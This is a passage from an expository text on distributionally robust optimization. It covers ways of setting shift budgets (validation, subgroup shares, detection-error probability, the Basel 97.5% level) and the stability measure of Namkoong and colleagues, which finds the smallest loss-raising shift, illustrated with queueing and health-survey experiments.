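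A better reply to the objection is that the radius does not have to shrink to zero. Earlier guarantees for general models had error terms that disappeared only as r went to zero. *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) removes those terms. It proves that, with high probability, the worst-case loss around the sample is at least the expected loss under every Q whose squared Wasserstein distance from P₀ is at most r(r − rₙ). Here rₙ, the allowance for sampling error, is of order 1/√n, and the distance is based on the mean squared movement of probability mass.

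Covering a shift of size s therefore requires a radius r of roughly s + rₙ/2. For s = 0.5, ignoring constants, r is 0.505 with 10,000 records and 0.552 with 100. As n grows, r falls towards 0.5.

The theorem also limits r to about half of what Azizian and colleagues call the critical radius. At the critical radius, the adversary can move all the probability to the point of highest loss for at least one of the models under consideration. That model's worst-case loss then doesn't depend on the data, as with the purchaser who ordered the maximum quantity. The proof assumes that the data lie in a bounded region and that the loss is smooth. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) extends similar guarantees to other transport costs and to losses with kinks, including those of many neural networks.

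The first three constructions address limited sampling from an unchanged source. Azizian and colleagues instead address how much to add for sampling error once the analyst has decided what shift to cover. Their theorem holds for every r in the permitted range, so it gives no reason to prefer s = 0.5 to s = 0.1. More records make rₙ smaller, but the analyst still has to choose s on other grounds.

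## Setting the size from past shifts, subgroup shares or convention

Many people think that choosing which shift to cover needs no further theory. A budget becomes usable when it corresponds to something people can observe, such as last year's forecast errors, or judge, such as the smallest group of patients a hospital must serve well.

### Why validation on one source favours small budgets

Cross-validation already ties the budget to observed losses, but it led to too small a budget in the earlier choice between an exponential loss and a fixed one. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017) explain why this tends to happen in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*.

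Suppose the loss of a decision x is (x − 1)² + xε, where ε is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average loss is lowest at x = 1. Under a KL budget r, the worst-case average loss is (x − 1)² + x√(2r), so the DRO solution is x = 1 − √(r/2).

| KL budget r | Decision x | Average loss at the source | Variance of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
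| 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 0.32 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Near x = 1 the average loss is almost flat, so a small step away barely increases it but immediately reduces the variance. Gotoh and colleagues prove that the same holds for smooth problems in general. With a large sample and a small budget, the fall in variance is almost an order of magnitude larger than the change in the mean.

The lower variance helps if the environment changes. If the mean of ε rises to 0.4, a KL divergence of 0.08, then x = 1 loses 0.40 on average and x = 0.8 loses 0.36. An analyst who scores each budget by its average loss on held-out source records sees only the loss that robustness adds, and so picks r = 0.

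With few records, a small shift budget can also improve average performance, because it can make the decision depend less on the particular sample. Gotoh and colleagues show that the budget can also worsen the average, and that the effect shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records. As records accumulate, cross-validation on data from a single source therefore tends towards a budget of zero, which gives no protection against shift.

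### What held-out sites and years add

An analyst with records from several hospitals or years can hold out one whole hospital or year instead of a random sample of records. The analyst then trains a model at each candidate budget on the remaining records and tests it on the held-out ones, to compare the budgets under a shift that really happened.

The analyst still has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose the exponential option had average losses of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.5 in three held-out years, compared with the fixed loss of 1.2. Its overall average is 1.13, so an analyst who minimises average loss picks a budget below 0.018 and keeps the exponential option, while one who minimises the loss in the worst year picks a larger budget and switches.

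When there are few past shifts, there is also a substantial chance that the next one will be larger than all of them. If the next change is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with k past changes, it will be the largest with probability 1/(k + 1). For the three year-to-year changes in the healthcare surveys, that probability is one in four. Reducing it to 5% requires 19 past changes, and the calculation doesn't hold if changes are getting larger over time.

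Data from more sites do not always help. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) point out in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* that extra datasets support only limited conclusions when they are too similar or when nobody can fully describe how they differ. Collecting data that differ in a chosen way can be unethical or too expensive. A lender, for instance, can't force customers to change their spending to test a credit model.

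### A radius learned from forecast errors

In July 2026, *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* used 20 large American stocks to test a Wasserstein radius set at a high quantile of forecast errors. One neural network forecasts the next day's returns, and another sets the radius from current market conditions.

The second network is trained with a penalty of 0.9 times the gap when the forecast error exceeds the radius, and 0.1 times the gap when it falls short. The average penalty is lowest when nine errors in ten fall within the radius. The portfolio is then chosen to maximise its forecast return minus the radius times the length of the vector of portfolio weights, along with terms for risk and trading costs. This length is 1 for a portfolio with a single stock and 0.22 for one spread evenly over 20, so a larger radius favours spreading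 the portfolio over more stocks.

On 515 test days, investing by the forecasts with no protection lost 25% a year. The learned radius earned 26.3% a year, and a fixed radius chosen on validation data earned 27.5%. The learned radius did slightly better on the worst 5% of days, with an average loss of 2.64% against 2.66%. In this test, having some protection mattered far more than adapting the radius. The learned radius also varied little, averaging 23.5 in calm markets and 25.3 in volatile ones. The test covered only one group of stocks over one period.

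The radius was supposed to cover 90% of errors but covered only 75.5%. The paper attributes the shortfall to tuning for investment performance and to a penalty on large radii. However, coverage stayed at about 75% when either the networks' performance tuning or the penalty was removed, so neither explains the gap alone. Coverage would also fall if forecast errors grew after the calibration period. The method assumes that market conditions will predict the size of forecast errors as they did in the training data, and a shift can break that relationship too.

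A forecast error is also a poor measure of distance between distributions. Suppose the forecast distribution is exactly right, and the standardised returns on 20 stocks are independent and normal. The shift is zero, but the 90% quantile of the error is 5.3 because returns still scatter around their mean. A radius set from past forecast errors therefore covers ordinary noise as well as mistakes in the forecast distribution.

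### A radius set by how often the bound holds

DRO produces a worst-case loss along with its decision, and an analyst can check how often actual losses stay below it. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (October 2026) first corrects the nominal distribution, then uses this check to choose the radius.

The correction uses outcomes that were not in the training data. For each outcome, the analyst finds the probability the model gave to that value or anything lower. If the model is well calibrated, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If 20% of them lie above 0.95, the model's upper tail is too thin, and the method moves probability upwards. It applies the same correction to every distribution in the ambiguity set, so it changes the set's shape as well as its centre.

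In simulations of the earlier purchasing problem, the method then tries radii from smallest to largest. For each radius, it finds the best order and its worst-case loss, then compares that loss with the average cost in each of 50 batches of ten outcomes. It keeps the first radius at which the average cost stays within the worst-case loss in at least 90% of batches.

When demand had only shifted, refitting the original model did about as well as diagnostic transport, given enough data. When the model had the wrong shape, such as a normal curve for demand with occasional surges, refitting could not fix it, and diagnostic transport came closer to the best possible order.

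The paper also tests diagnostic transport on power outages in Indianapolis from January 2017 to August 2024. Each month a planner decides how many hours of outage to prepare for at each substation. Preparing for an hour costs 0.1, and each hour of shortfall costs 1. The method multiplies a baseline radius by a factor that depends on coverage over the previous 12 months. If coverage was 80%, the factor rises by 1, and if it was 100%, the factor falls by only 0.11. Over most of the period, including in severe outages, the method had lower and more stable excess costs than DRO with either a fixed or a regularly refitted model.

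This feedback raises the factor only after losses have occurred. Suppose coverage has been 95% and the factor is 1 when a sudden change makes the bound fail everywhere. The factor rises to 1.3 after one month, 2.4 after two and 4.3 after three. The rule works well if next month resembles the past year, or if conditions drift slowly enough for the factor to keep up.

The paper's formal guarantee also requires independent calibration records from the same population as the new case, and its radius shrinks to zero as the records accumulate, like the confidence-based radii of the previous section. The outage study does not meet this requirement, and the paper keeps the study's results separate from the guarantee.

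A bound can have high coverage even when the ambiguity set does not contain the true distribution. For example, a purchaser who orders the maximum quantity at a cost of 1 will never pay more than 1, so the bound always holds, however bad the demand model is.

### The smallest group to protect

CVaR covers any target population that resembles a group making up at least a fraction α of the source, so an analyst can set α to the share of the smallest group the model must serve well. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) treats α this way. For example, a health service that wants to protect every group of at least 5% of its patients sets α = 0.05 and does not have to list the groups.

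The same idea works for a group that is expected to grow. If people over 80 make up 5% of patients today and will make up 20% in ten years, each of them becomes four times as likely to appear in the data. If nothing else about the patients changes, α = 0.25 is enough.

The worst-group loss depends on how the analyst defines a group. The healthcare classifiers had a CVaR of 100% at α = 0.15 because the worst group could consist entirely of their mistakes, but that group can be identified only after the mistakes are known. If groups may depend only on characteristics known in advance, such as age and medical history, the analyst first averages the loss over people with the same characteristics. A classifier with a 15% chance of error for everyone then has a worst-group error rate of 15% at every α.

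Performance on small groups is hard to measure. The error limit in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* grows as α approaches zero, and the paper conjectures that no method can avoid this. In the medical data used in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), small groups and rare events made the estimates imprecise. None of the methods it tested consistently improved on ordinary training.

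That comparison also found that the worst group is hard to define. CVaR ranks groups by loss alone, but some conditions are harder to predict in some patients than in others. The group with the highest loss may therefore already have a model close to the best possible, while another group with a lower loss has more to gain.

### Limiting what may change

People often know which part of an environment will change but not by how much. Subbaswamy and colleagues ask the user to divide the variables into those whose distribution stays fixed, those whose distribution may shift given the fixed ones, and the rest, which depend on the other two sets as before. Their method then finds the subgroup on which the model performs worst, among those that make up a share α of the population and have the same distribution of fixed variables as the full population.

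For example, suppose half of a hospital's patients are old and doctors order a blood test for half of each age group. A diagnostic model has these error rates:

| | No test | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 2% | 6% |
| Old | 10% | 20% |

The average error rate is 9.5%. If anything may shift, the worst half of patients are the old ones, with an error rate of 15%, and the worst quarter are the old patients with a test, at 20%. If only test ordering may shift, the worst case at α = 0.5 is that every patient has a test, which gives an error rate of 13%. A smaller α can't make it worse. Restricting the kind of shift therefore removes the need to choose its size precisely here, provided the restriction is correct. If the new hospital also has older patients, the error rate can exceed 13%.

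Subbaswamy and colleagues tried this on a sepsis model trained at one hospital, where doctors ordered a particular test for 11% of patients. A second hospital had similar patients but ordered the test for 23%. At α = 0.39, the worst-case group at the first hospital also had a 23% ordering rate, and the model's estimated accuracy in that group was close to its actual accuracy at the second hospital. The match is encouraging, but it comes from only one pair of hospitals, and the researchers needed the second hospital's ordering rate to find the right α.

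Their method can change how often events occur in the data but can't add events that are missing from it. They give the example of an intensive care unit, where some events occur that never occur in an emergency department. Emergency department records therefore can't show how a model would perform in intensive care, whatever the value of α.

A planner can also restrict where in the range of outcomes a shift may occur. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, divide this range into regions and give each its own Wasserstein budget. An electricity company that trusts its forecasts of normal demand but not of peak demand could allow a large shift in the peak region and a small one elsewhere. Papagoudis and Boskos set the budgets to reach a chosen coverage over a stated class of distributions, so the user must describe the plausible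 distributions instead of supplying a radius.

### How easily data would reveal the shift

Economists face a similar problem when a policymaker's model may be wrong in ways that past data can't reveal. In *Robustness* (2008), Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent propose guarding against alternative models that are hard to tell apart from the policymaker's own.

The detection-error probability describes how often a statistician would confuse two distributions, P and Q, after seeing n records that all came from one of them. The statistician picks the distribution under which the records are more likely, and the detection-error probability is the average of the error rate when P is true and the error rate when Q is true. It is 50% when the distributions are identical and approaches zero as they move apart. The analyst chooses a level, commonly 10% or 20%, and uses the budget at which the detection-error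 probability for the worst-case distribution equals that level.

For a normal loss whose mean shifts, the detection-error probability is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −√(nr/2), where r is the shift budget and n is the number of records. Setting this probability to 10% gives r = 3.28/n, and setting it to 20% gives r = 1.42/n. With 100 records, the budgets are 0.033 and 0.014. The empirical likelihood budget of 1.92/n corresponds to a detection-error probability of about 16%, so the two methods give budgets of similar size, and both shrink as the sample grows.

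Most people find it easier to judge a one-in-ten chance that a statistician would be fooled than a KL divergence of 0.033. But that chance concerns mistakes that could go undetected in the existing data, and a future shift may do damage even if it is obvious as soon as it happens.

The method is more informative about future shifts if n is the number of new records the analyst will see before revising the decision. With 30 records and a level of 10%, the budget is 0.11, which allows the mean of a normal loss to move by up to 0.47 standard deviations. The analyst would usually detect a larger shift by the time of the revision, but the decision is unprotected against it until then. This is a serious drawback if a single bad month can bankrupt a firm.

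### A frontier of mean against variance

Gotoh and colleagues recommend weighing each budget's benefits against its drawbacks. They penalise the imagined adversary for moving away from P, and the penalty weakens as a parameter δ increases. Each value of δ corresponds to some budget r.

The procedure draws many samples from the original records, with replacement, and finds the DRO decision for each sample at each δ. It then calculates the mean and variance of each decision's results on the original records and averages them over the samples. Plotting these averages for each δ gives a frontier that shows how much average performance the analyst gives up for each reduction in variance.

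They applied it to portfolios of ten American industries, using 50 months of returns from 1968 to 1972. The variance fell quickly relative to the mean until δ reached about 5, and they judged a value between 2 and 5 reasonable. Maximising the mean alone would have given δ = 0. Ambiguity sets with 90%, 95% and 99% confidence would have given δ = 30, 31 and 33, values that reduced the mean substantially. In three later 50-month periods, ending in 1985, a higher δ again lowered both the mean and the variance.

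The frontier shows the trade-off, but the analyst still has to pick a point on it. Gotoh and colleagues accept that some investors might prefer a δ above 10. Ma and colleagues conclude from their standard-deviation approximation that the radius controls the investor's attitude to risk.

That conclusion makes it hard to treat the budget as a description of a shift, because two investors who expect the same market changes can choose different budgets if one dislikes variance more. The frontier also comes from resampling the source, so it contains no information about the size of the next shift.

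### The Basel tail level

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, sets the tail fraction for banks that use internal models of market risk to calculate regulatory capital. Under *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019), these banks must calculate expected shortfall, the committee's name for CVaR, at the 97.5% level, which is α = 0.025 in the notation used here.

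The 97.5% level comes from an older rule, under which banks used value-at-risk at 99%. The Committee wanted a measure that would also reflect the size of losses beyond the threshold. In *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013), it explained that expected shortfall at 97.5% would capture a broadly similar level of risk while giving more stable results. For a normally distributed loss, the two measures are almost identical, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. For losses with heavier tails, expected shortfall is higher. For a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, for example, expected shortfall is 5.04 and value-at-risk is 4.54.

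Interpreted as a shift budget, α = 0.025 protects against any environment in which no outcome is more than 40 times as likely as before. The Committee did not derive α this way, and the factor of 40 is not an estimate of how much markets change.

The rule deals with changing markets mainly through the nominal distribution. A bank has to search back to at least 2007 for the 12 months in which its current portfolio would have lost the most, and calculate expected shortfall from that period. Some of today's market prices don't have records going back that far, so the bank may use a reduced set of prices and scale up the result. If the reduced set gives an expected shortfall of 30 for the stress period and 10 for the past year, and the full set gives 12 for the past year, the bank reports 30 × 12/10 = 36.

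The rule therefore combines a conventional tail fraction with a shift taken from history. A common level is useful even if its origin is arbitrary, because supervisors can compare banks and no bank can lower its capital requirement by choosing a more convenient α. These are good reasons for a regulator to fix a number, but not for a hospital or a retailer to use 97.5%.

### When the next shift is larger or of a new kind

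A common objection to all these methods is that the next shift may be larger than any past shift or any shift that someone can name. A bank that searched its records in 2006 for the worst 12 months would have had no data from the 2008 financial crisis. The subgroup method covers only groups already in the data, and a new hospital may treat patients unlike any of them.

Defenders can reply that a budget states which changes the decision can withstand and need not cover everything that might happen. If the budget is based on past years or group shares, other people can check the reasoning and revise the budget when conditions change. Not choosing a budget means ordinary training, which corresponds to r = 0 and offers no protection even against shifts that have already happened several times.

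This reply works well when the uncertainty is mainly about the size of the shift. An analyst can add a margin to the largest past shift, or restrict the kind of change considered so that its harm has a limit, as with the 13% error rate in the blood-test example. The reply is much weaker when the kind of shift is uncertain. If the new hospital uses a different test, the 13% limit no longer applies, and the analyst can't tell from the old records what margin would be enough.

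## Stating a tolerance and measuring the smallest shift that breaches it

An analyst who cannot say how much the environment will change can often still say how bad a result would be unacceptable. A hospital may have no idea how different next year's patients will be, but know that it would withdraw a model that was wrong about a third of them. Namkoong and colleagues start from this second number. The analyst states a tolerance τ, the highest acceptable expected loss, and calculates the size of the smallest shift that raises the expected loss to τ. They call this size the stability of the system:

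I(τ) = inf{D(Q‖P) : E_Q[R] ≥ τ},

where D is the KL divergence. They credit the measure to earlier work by Lemaître and by Bachoc, and concentrate on how accurately anyone can estimate it from data.

A stability of 0.3 means that the expected loss stays below τ in every environment whose divergence from P is less than 0.3, so higher stability is better. Larger shifts may still be harmless. In the earlier example with ten features, a shift of 1.25 raised the expected loss no more than a shift of 0.125 could have. Adding irrelevant features does not change I(τ), because the smallest harmful shift reweights records based only on their losses.

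Namkoong and colleagues argue that analysts and engineers can usually use past data and knowledge of the field to set a tolerable monetary loss or error rate. If a system has several goals, each needs its own tolerance. An online platform's revenue, for example, could be stable while its customer satisfaction is fragile.

The calculation uses only losses from the source. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, sort evaluation methods by whether the analyst has labelled data, unlabelled data or no data from the new environment. They put stability in the last group, which they consider generally the hardest.

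### The formula and the shift that attains it

The definition calls for a search over every possible distribution, but a classical result reduces it to a search for one number, λ. By the Donsker–Varadhan inequality used earlier for W(r), any distribution Q and any λ ≥ 0 satisfy

D(Q‖P) ≥ λE_Q[R] − ln E_P[e^(λR)].

If Q breaches the tolerance, E_Q[R] is at least τ, so Q's divergence from P is at least λτ − ln E_P[e^(λR)]. Each λ therefore gives a lower bound on the size of a shift that breaches the tolerance, and the largest of these bounds is the most informative.

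The exponential tilt described earlier reaches that limit. The log ratio of its probability to P's is λR − ln E_P[e^(λR)], and averaging this under the tilted distribution gives its divergence from P. Raising λ puts more weight on large losses and so raises the tilted mean. At the λ where that mean equals τ, the divergence is exactly λτ − ln E_P[e^(λR)], and no harmful shift can be smaller. Hence

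I(τ) = sup over λ ≥ 0 of λτ − ln E_P[e^(λR)].

We can check the formula against the earlier two-outcome example, where doubling the probability of the larger loss raised the mean from 1.4 to 1.8. At a tolerance of 1.8, a tilt with λ = 0.203 produces the same shift. The formula gives a divergence of 0.365 − 0.321 = 0.044, which matches the direct calculation.

For an exponential loss with mean 1, E_P[e^(λR)] is 1/(1 − λ) when λ is below 1. The quantity to maximise is λτ + ln(1 − λ), which peaks at λ = 1 − 1/τ. Substituting that value gives

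I(τ) = τ − 1 − ln τ,

the cost given earlier for raising the mean from 1 to τ. For a normal loss, I(τ) is half the squared distance from the mean to τ, measured in standard deviations. The table compares two losses that both have a mean and standard deviation of 1.

| Tolerance τ | Stability, exponential loss | Stability, normal loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.901 | 2.000 |
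| 5 | 2.391 | 8.000 |

At a tolerance just above the mean, the two losses are almost equally stable. At higher tolerances, a much smaller shift is enough to push the exponential loss over the limit, because large losses are already fairly common and a small shift can make them more common.

The stability I(τ) stays the same if an analyst converts both the losses and the tolerance to another currency or unit, such as from euros to cents, or adds the same fixed cost to both.

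Namkoong and colleagues admit that their choice of KL is somewhat arbitrary. They conjecture that the distance matters less for stability than for DRO, because stability compares distributions of a single number, the loss. The two losses in the table give some reason to doubt this. Under a Wasserstein distance on the loss itself, the smallest harmful shift is τ minus the mean, so the two would be equally stable at every tolerance.

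KL has its own limitation when tails are heavier than exponential, because stability is then zero at every tolerance. A Pareto loss, for example, has an infinite worst-case loss under any positive KL budget. Moving a tiny probability ε onto losses of around 1/ε raises the mean by about 1, while the divergence is of order ε·ln(1/ε) and vanishes as ε shrinks. Two systems with Pareto losses would therefore both score zero, even if one has far larger extreme losses.

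### Stability as a rate of bad luck

I(τ) also measures how quickly chance breaches of the tolerance become rarer over longer periods when there is no shift. Suppose a firm's daily loss is exponential with mean 1, the days are independent and the environment never changes. The average loss over several days will sometimes reach 2 by chance. The Chernoff inequality, applied to the total loss over m days, bounds the probability of this by e^(−m·I(2)), or e^(−0.307m). Over ten days the bound is 4.6% and the true probability is 0.5%. The bound is loose, but over long periods it falls at about the same exponential rate as the true probability, so each extra ten days makes such an average roughly 20 times less likely.

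I is known in probability theory as the large-deviations rate function, which is why Namkoong and colleagues chose the letter. A stability value I(τ) can therefore be converted into days. After ln 100 (4.61) divided by I(τ) days, the chance of averaging τ through bad luck is guaranteed to be at most 1%. At τ = 2, that is about 15 days for the exponential loss in the table and about 9 for the normal one.

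Unlike bad luck, a recession does not average out over a year, and I(τ) gives no information about how likely a recession is.

### Estimating stability with a one-dimensional search

In practice the analyst has a sample of n losses and not the distribution P. The estimator replaces the expectation in the formula with a sample average:

Î(τ) = sup over λ ≥ 0 of λτ − ln[(e^(λR₁) + … + e^(λRₙ))/n].

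To find the best λ, the computer weights each record in proportion to e^(λR) and compares the weighted average loss with τ. If the average is below τ, λ must be larger, and if it is above, λ must be smaller.

Suppose the five losses are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 and 3.0, which average 1, and the tolerance is 2. The weighted average is 1.69 at λ = 0.5, which is too low, and 2.38 at λ = 1, which is too high. At λ = 0.75 it is 2.06. Continuing to halve the interval gives λ = 0.706 and an estimated stability of 0.37. At that λ, the single record with the largest loss carries 59% of the weight in the tilted sample, up from 20% in the original.

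An analyst could instead smooth the data into a continuous density and then calculate stability from it. Namkoong and colleagues tried this and found that its error shrank much more slowly than the direct estimate's as the sample grew. In their queueing simulation, the direct estimate was better by several orders of magnitude.

### High tolerances need far more data

The estimate uses an average of e^(λR), which converges at the usual rate of 1/√n only if the variance of e^(λR) is finite, and so only if E_P[e^(2λR)] is finite. For the exponential loss, this requires λ < 1/2. Since λ = 1 − 1/τ, the usual rate holds for tolerances below 2. Beyond that, a few very large values dominate the average.

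Namkoong and colleagues work out how much this costs for losses whose tails resemble those of a gamma distribution with shape s and rate σ. The probability of a loss above t then falls like e^(−σt), apart from slower-changing factors. They ask how small the error can be for the best possible estimator, judged on the least favourable distribution in this class. Up to logarithmic factors, the answer is of order

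n^(−min(1/2, s/(στ))).

The exponential loss with mean 1 corresponds to s = 1 and σ = 1, so the exponent is 1/τ once τ passes 2.

| Tolerance τ | Stability I(τ) | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.09 | 1/2 | 4 times as much |
| 4 | 1.61 | 1/4 | 16 times as much |
| 6 | 3.21 | 1/6 | 64 times as much |
| 10 | 6.70 | 1/10 | 1,024 times as much |

A better estimator would not remove this error. The proof constructs two distributions whose densities have the same form up to a loss of about (ln n)/σ and differ only beyond it. A sample of n records contains roughly one loss that large, so nobody can reliably tell from the sample which distribution produced it. The two distributions' stabilities differ by about the amount in the formula, so any estimator must be wrong by about that much for at least one of them.

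The formula also implies that for a fixed tolerance, a lighter tail (a larger σ) makes stability harder to estimate. The estimate depends on losses near and above τ, and the analyst has seen fewer of these when the system is safer.

These rates assume that σ is known. Namkoong and colleagues show that if the tail rate is even slightly uncertain, no estimator's error can shrink faster than 1/ln n. At that rate, halving the error requires squaring the sample size, for example from 10,000 records to 100 million.

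For losses with tails lighter than exponential, such as normal or bounded losses, the rate returns to 1/√n at every tolerance, but the error can still be large when the tolerance is far above the mean. With 10,000 records of a normal loss and a tolerance one standard deviation above the mean, the true stability is 0.5 and the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.013. At three standard deviations, the true stability is 4.5 and the standard error is about 0.9.

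### When missing outcomes look like stability

If the tolerance in the five-loss sample rises from 2 to 3, the largest loss, a reweighted sample can average 3 only if all the weight is on the record with that loss. The estimated stability is then ln 5, or 1.61. At a tolerance of 3.1, no reweighting can bring the average loss up to the tolerance, so the estimated stability is infinite.

If those five losses came from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the true stability at a tolerance of 3.1 is only 0.97. The analyst found no shift that breaches the tolerance because the sample contains no loss above it. More generally, an estimate from n records is either at most ln n or infinite.

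Small samples often contain no loss as large as the tolerance, which makes the estimated stability infinite. At a tolerance of 4, the exponential loss has a true stability of 1.61, but the estimate is infinite in 16% of samples of 100 records and 57% of samples of 30. If a firm compares an established system with 10,000 records to a new one with 30, and the two have identical loss distributions, the new system will appear perfectly stable more often than not.

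Smoothing makes the estimate finite but doesn't supply the missing information, so the estimate depends on the curve the analyst chooses. If the analyst replaces each of the five losses with a narrow normal curve, the estimate at 3.1 is 2.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and 3.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05.

Pareto losses produce a related error. Their true stability is zero, but any finite sample has a largest loss, so the estimate is positive at every tolerance above the sample average. The estimate approaches zero only as more extreme losses enter the sample.

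An infinite value is sometimes correct because the loss has a real upper limit. No shift can raise an error rate above 100%, for example, and a contract may cap a firm's liability. The analyst has to know whether the system limits the loss or the records just don't include larger losses. Namkoong and colleagues say the method works best with diverse source data, which are less likely to leave out such losses.

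### Scheduling jobs in a queue

The first of their two experiments is the queueing simulation mentioned earlier. Each run lasts 100 units of time, and a job that spends time x in the system costs x², 3x² or 6x², depending on its type. The loss R is the total cost at the end of the run.

The simple formula in that comparison is the generalised c-μ rule. For the oldest waiting job of each type, it multiplies the rate at which the job's cost is growing by the speed at which the server handles that type. The server then takes the job with the highest product. A job of the third type that has waited 2 units is adding cost at a rate of 24, and one of the first type that has waited 5 is adding cost at a rate of 10, so at equal service speeds the server takes the third-type job. The neural network is trained with deep Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how good each choice is.

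Namkoong and colleagues simulated 100,000 runs of each policy. They set the tolerance at 3,720.66, about twice the average cost of the neural network. The network had the lowest average cost, so it started furthest below the tolerance. The figures differ between the paper's first version, released in 2022, and its 2024 revision. The journal *Operations Research* published the paper in 2026.

| Policy | Average cost, 2022 | Stability, 2022 | Average cost, 2024 | Stability, 2024 |
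|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised c-μ rule | 1,904 | 0.236 | 1,929 | 0.212 |
| Deep Q-learning | 1,869 | 0.225 | 1,862 | 0.157 |
| First come, first served | 2,337 | 0.108 | 2,346 | 0.039 |

In both versions the c-μ rule is the most stable policy, even though its average cost is slightly higher than the network's. The gap in stability between the two policies widened as the tolerance rose. The 2024 figures imply that the chance of 20 independent runs averaging more than the tolerance is at most 1.4% for the c-μ rule, 4.3% for the network, and 46% for first come, first served.

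The size of the advantage is much less certain than its direction. The c-μ rule's lead over the network is 5% in the 2022 figures and 35% in the 2024 figures. The estimate for first come, first served fell by almost two thirds, although no policy's average cost changed by more than 1.5%. A likely reason is that squaring the delays produces a few runs with extremely high costs. With 100,000 runs, an average of 2,346 and this tolerance, a single run with a cost of 100,000 would keep the estimate at or below 0.09, regardless of the other runs.

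To test the ranking, Namkoong and colleagues changed the simulated environment in five ways: a steady rise in arrivals, a sudden jump in arrivals, a steady slowdown in service, a rise in arrivals combined with slowing service, and cyclical arrivals. They did not update the c-μ rule for these changes, so it kept using the original service speeds. They report that it held up considerably better than the neural network, in line with the earlier stability estimates.

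This is useful support, but the test was an easy one. Four of the five shifts increase the load on the server, and researchers already knew that the c-μ rule handles surges in demand well. In the 2024 revision, Namkoong and colleagues added that the measure is "no panacea". They found that stability may give little information about which policy will do better when the real shift does not resemble the worst-case tilt.

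### Predicting who will visit a doctor

The second experiment is the healthcare example, which uses real changes over time. The models use 396 features from the National Health Interview Survey to predict whether a person on a low income had visited a doctor's office in the previous two weeks. Namkoong and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the 2015 data, in addition to the random forest and the gradient-boosted trees (built with LightGBM).

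Like CVaR, stability adds no information beyond the error rate if the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, because the error rate then determines the whole distribution of the loss. With the error rates and tolerance given below, the three stabilities would be 0.244, 0.240 and 0.234, in the same order as accuracy.

Namkoong and colleagues therefore allowed only some characteristics of the population to shift, much as Subbaswamy and colleagues did for blood tests. In the 2022 version, the characteristics that could shift included gender, education, working hours, hospital stays and the number of home visits by health professionals. They assumed that people who share these characteristics would otherwise stay the same. The loss for each person is then the model's expected error rate among everyone with the same characteristics.

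Nobody observes that error rate directly, so they estimated it in four steps, each with a separate part of the data:

- They trained the prediction model on 80% of the records.
- They used another 10% to adjust its predicted probabilities to the frequencies of actual visits.
- On 5%, they trained a second model, a random forest, to predict the first model's errors from the chosen characteristics.
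- On the last 5%, they applied the stability formula to the predicted error rates.

They set the tolerance at an error rate of 44.1%, about three times LightGBM's average error. Namkoong and colleagues obtained these results in 2022:

| Model | Test error in 2015 | Stability at τ = 0.441 |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 14.87% | 0.638 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.709 |

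LightGBM was the most accurate model and the least stable, and it remained the least stable at tolerances from 28% to 50%. In tests on the surveys from 2016 to 2018, its accuracy fell sharply while the other two models held steady. The result was similar for the area under the curve, which measures how well a model ranks people by their chance of a visit, whatever the cut-off for predicting one. The researchers traced the failure to the number of home visits, which LightGBM had relied on too heavily and whose distribution changed considerably after 2015.

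The paper's most persuasive result is that an analyst with only the 2015 data could have used the stability estimates to avoid the model that later failed, even though that model had the best average accuracy on that data.

The measure did worse on finer comparisons. Logistic regression's estimate was 36% higher than the random forest's, but the two models performed about equally well in later years. Namkoong and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the measure may be too conservative for such fine distinctions. The random forest's estimate was also only 11% higher than LightGBM's, although the random forest's performance held up and LightGBM's did not. Grouping the models by the size of these gaps would therefore have wrongly put the random forest with LightGBM instead of logistic regression.

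The second model may also fail to predict where the errors fall, in which case it assigns everyone an error rate close to the average of 15%. No reweighting can then raise the error rate to 44%, so the stability estimate is infinite. A prediction model whose mistakes are hard to explain from the chosen characteristics will therefore look more robust than it is, for the same reason that a model tested on a sample without large losses does.

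The result depends heavily on which characteristics the analyst allows to shift. In the 2024 revision, Namkoong and colleagues used a longer list for the main result, adding characteristics such as insurance coverage and family spending on medical care. LightGBM was again clearly the least stable. They kept the original list as an example of the method's limits and left a principled way to choose characteristics to future research. Both lists include home visits, the variable behind LightGBM's failure. An analyst in 2015 who expected home visits to stay the same would have left them out and might have missed the weakness.

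The choice of loss also changed how robust LightGBM looked in the healthcare example. Namkoong and colleagues calculated two measures that use a conventional shift budget, CVaR and the worst-case loss under a KL budget, for the three models. With cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, LightGBM looked more robust than logistic regression. With the error rate given a person's characteristics, LightGBM was the least robust of the three, which agreed with the stability estimates.

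## The smallest harmful change in statistics, corrupted data and stress testing

Statisticians, bank supervisors and decision theorists also look for the smallest harmful change, but they study other failures, such as a treatment effect that changes sign or a bank that runs short of capital. They also measure distance differently, and some of their measures allow changes that KL divergence rules out.

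### How far a finding is from changing sign

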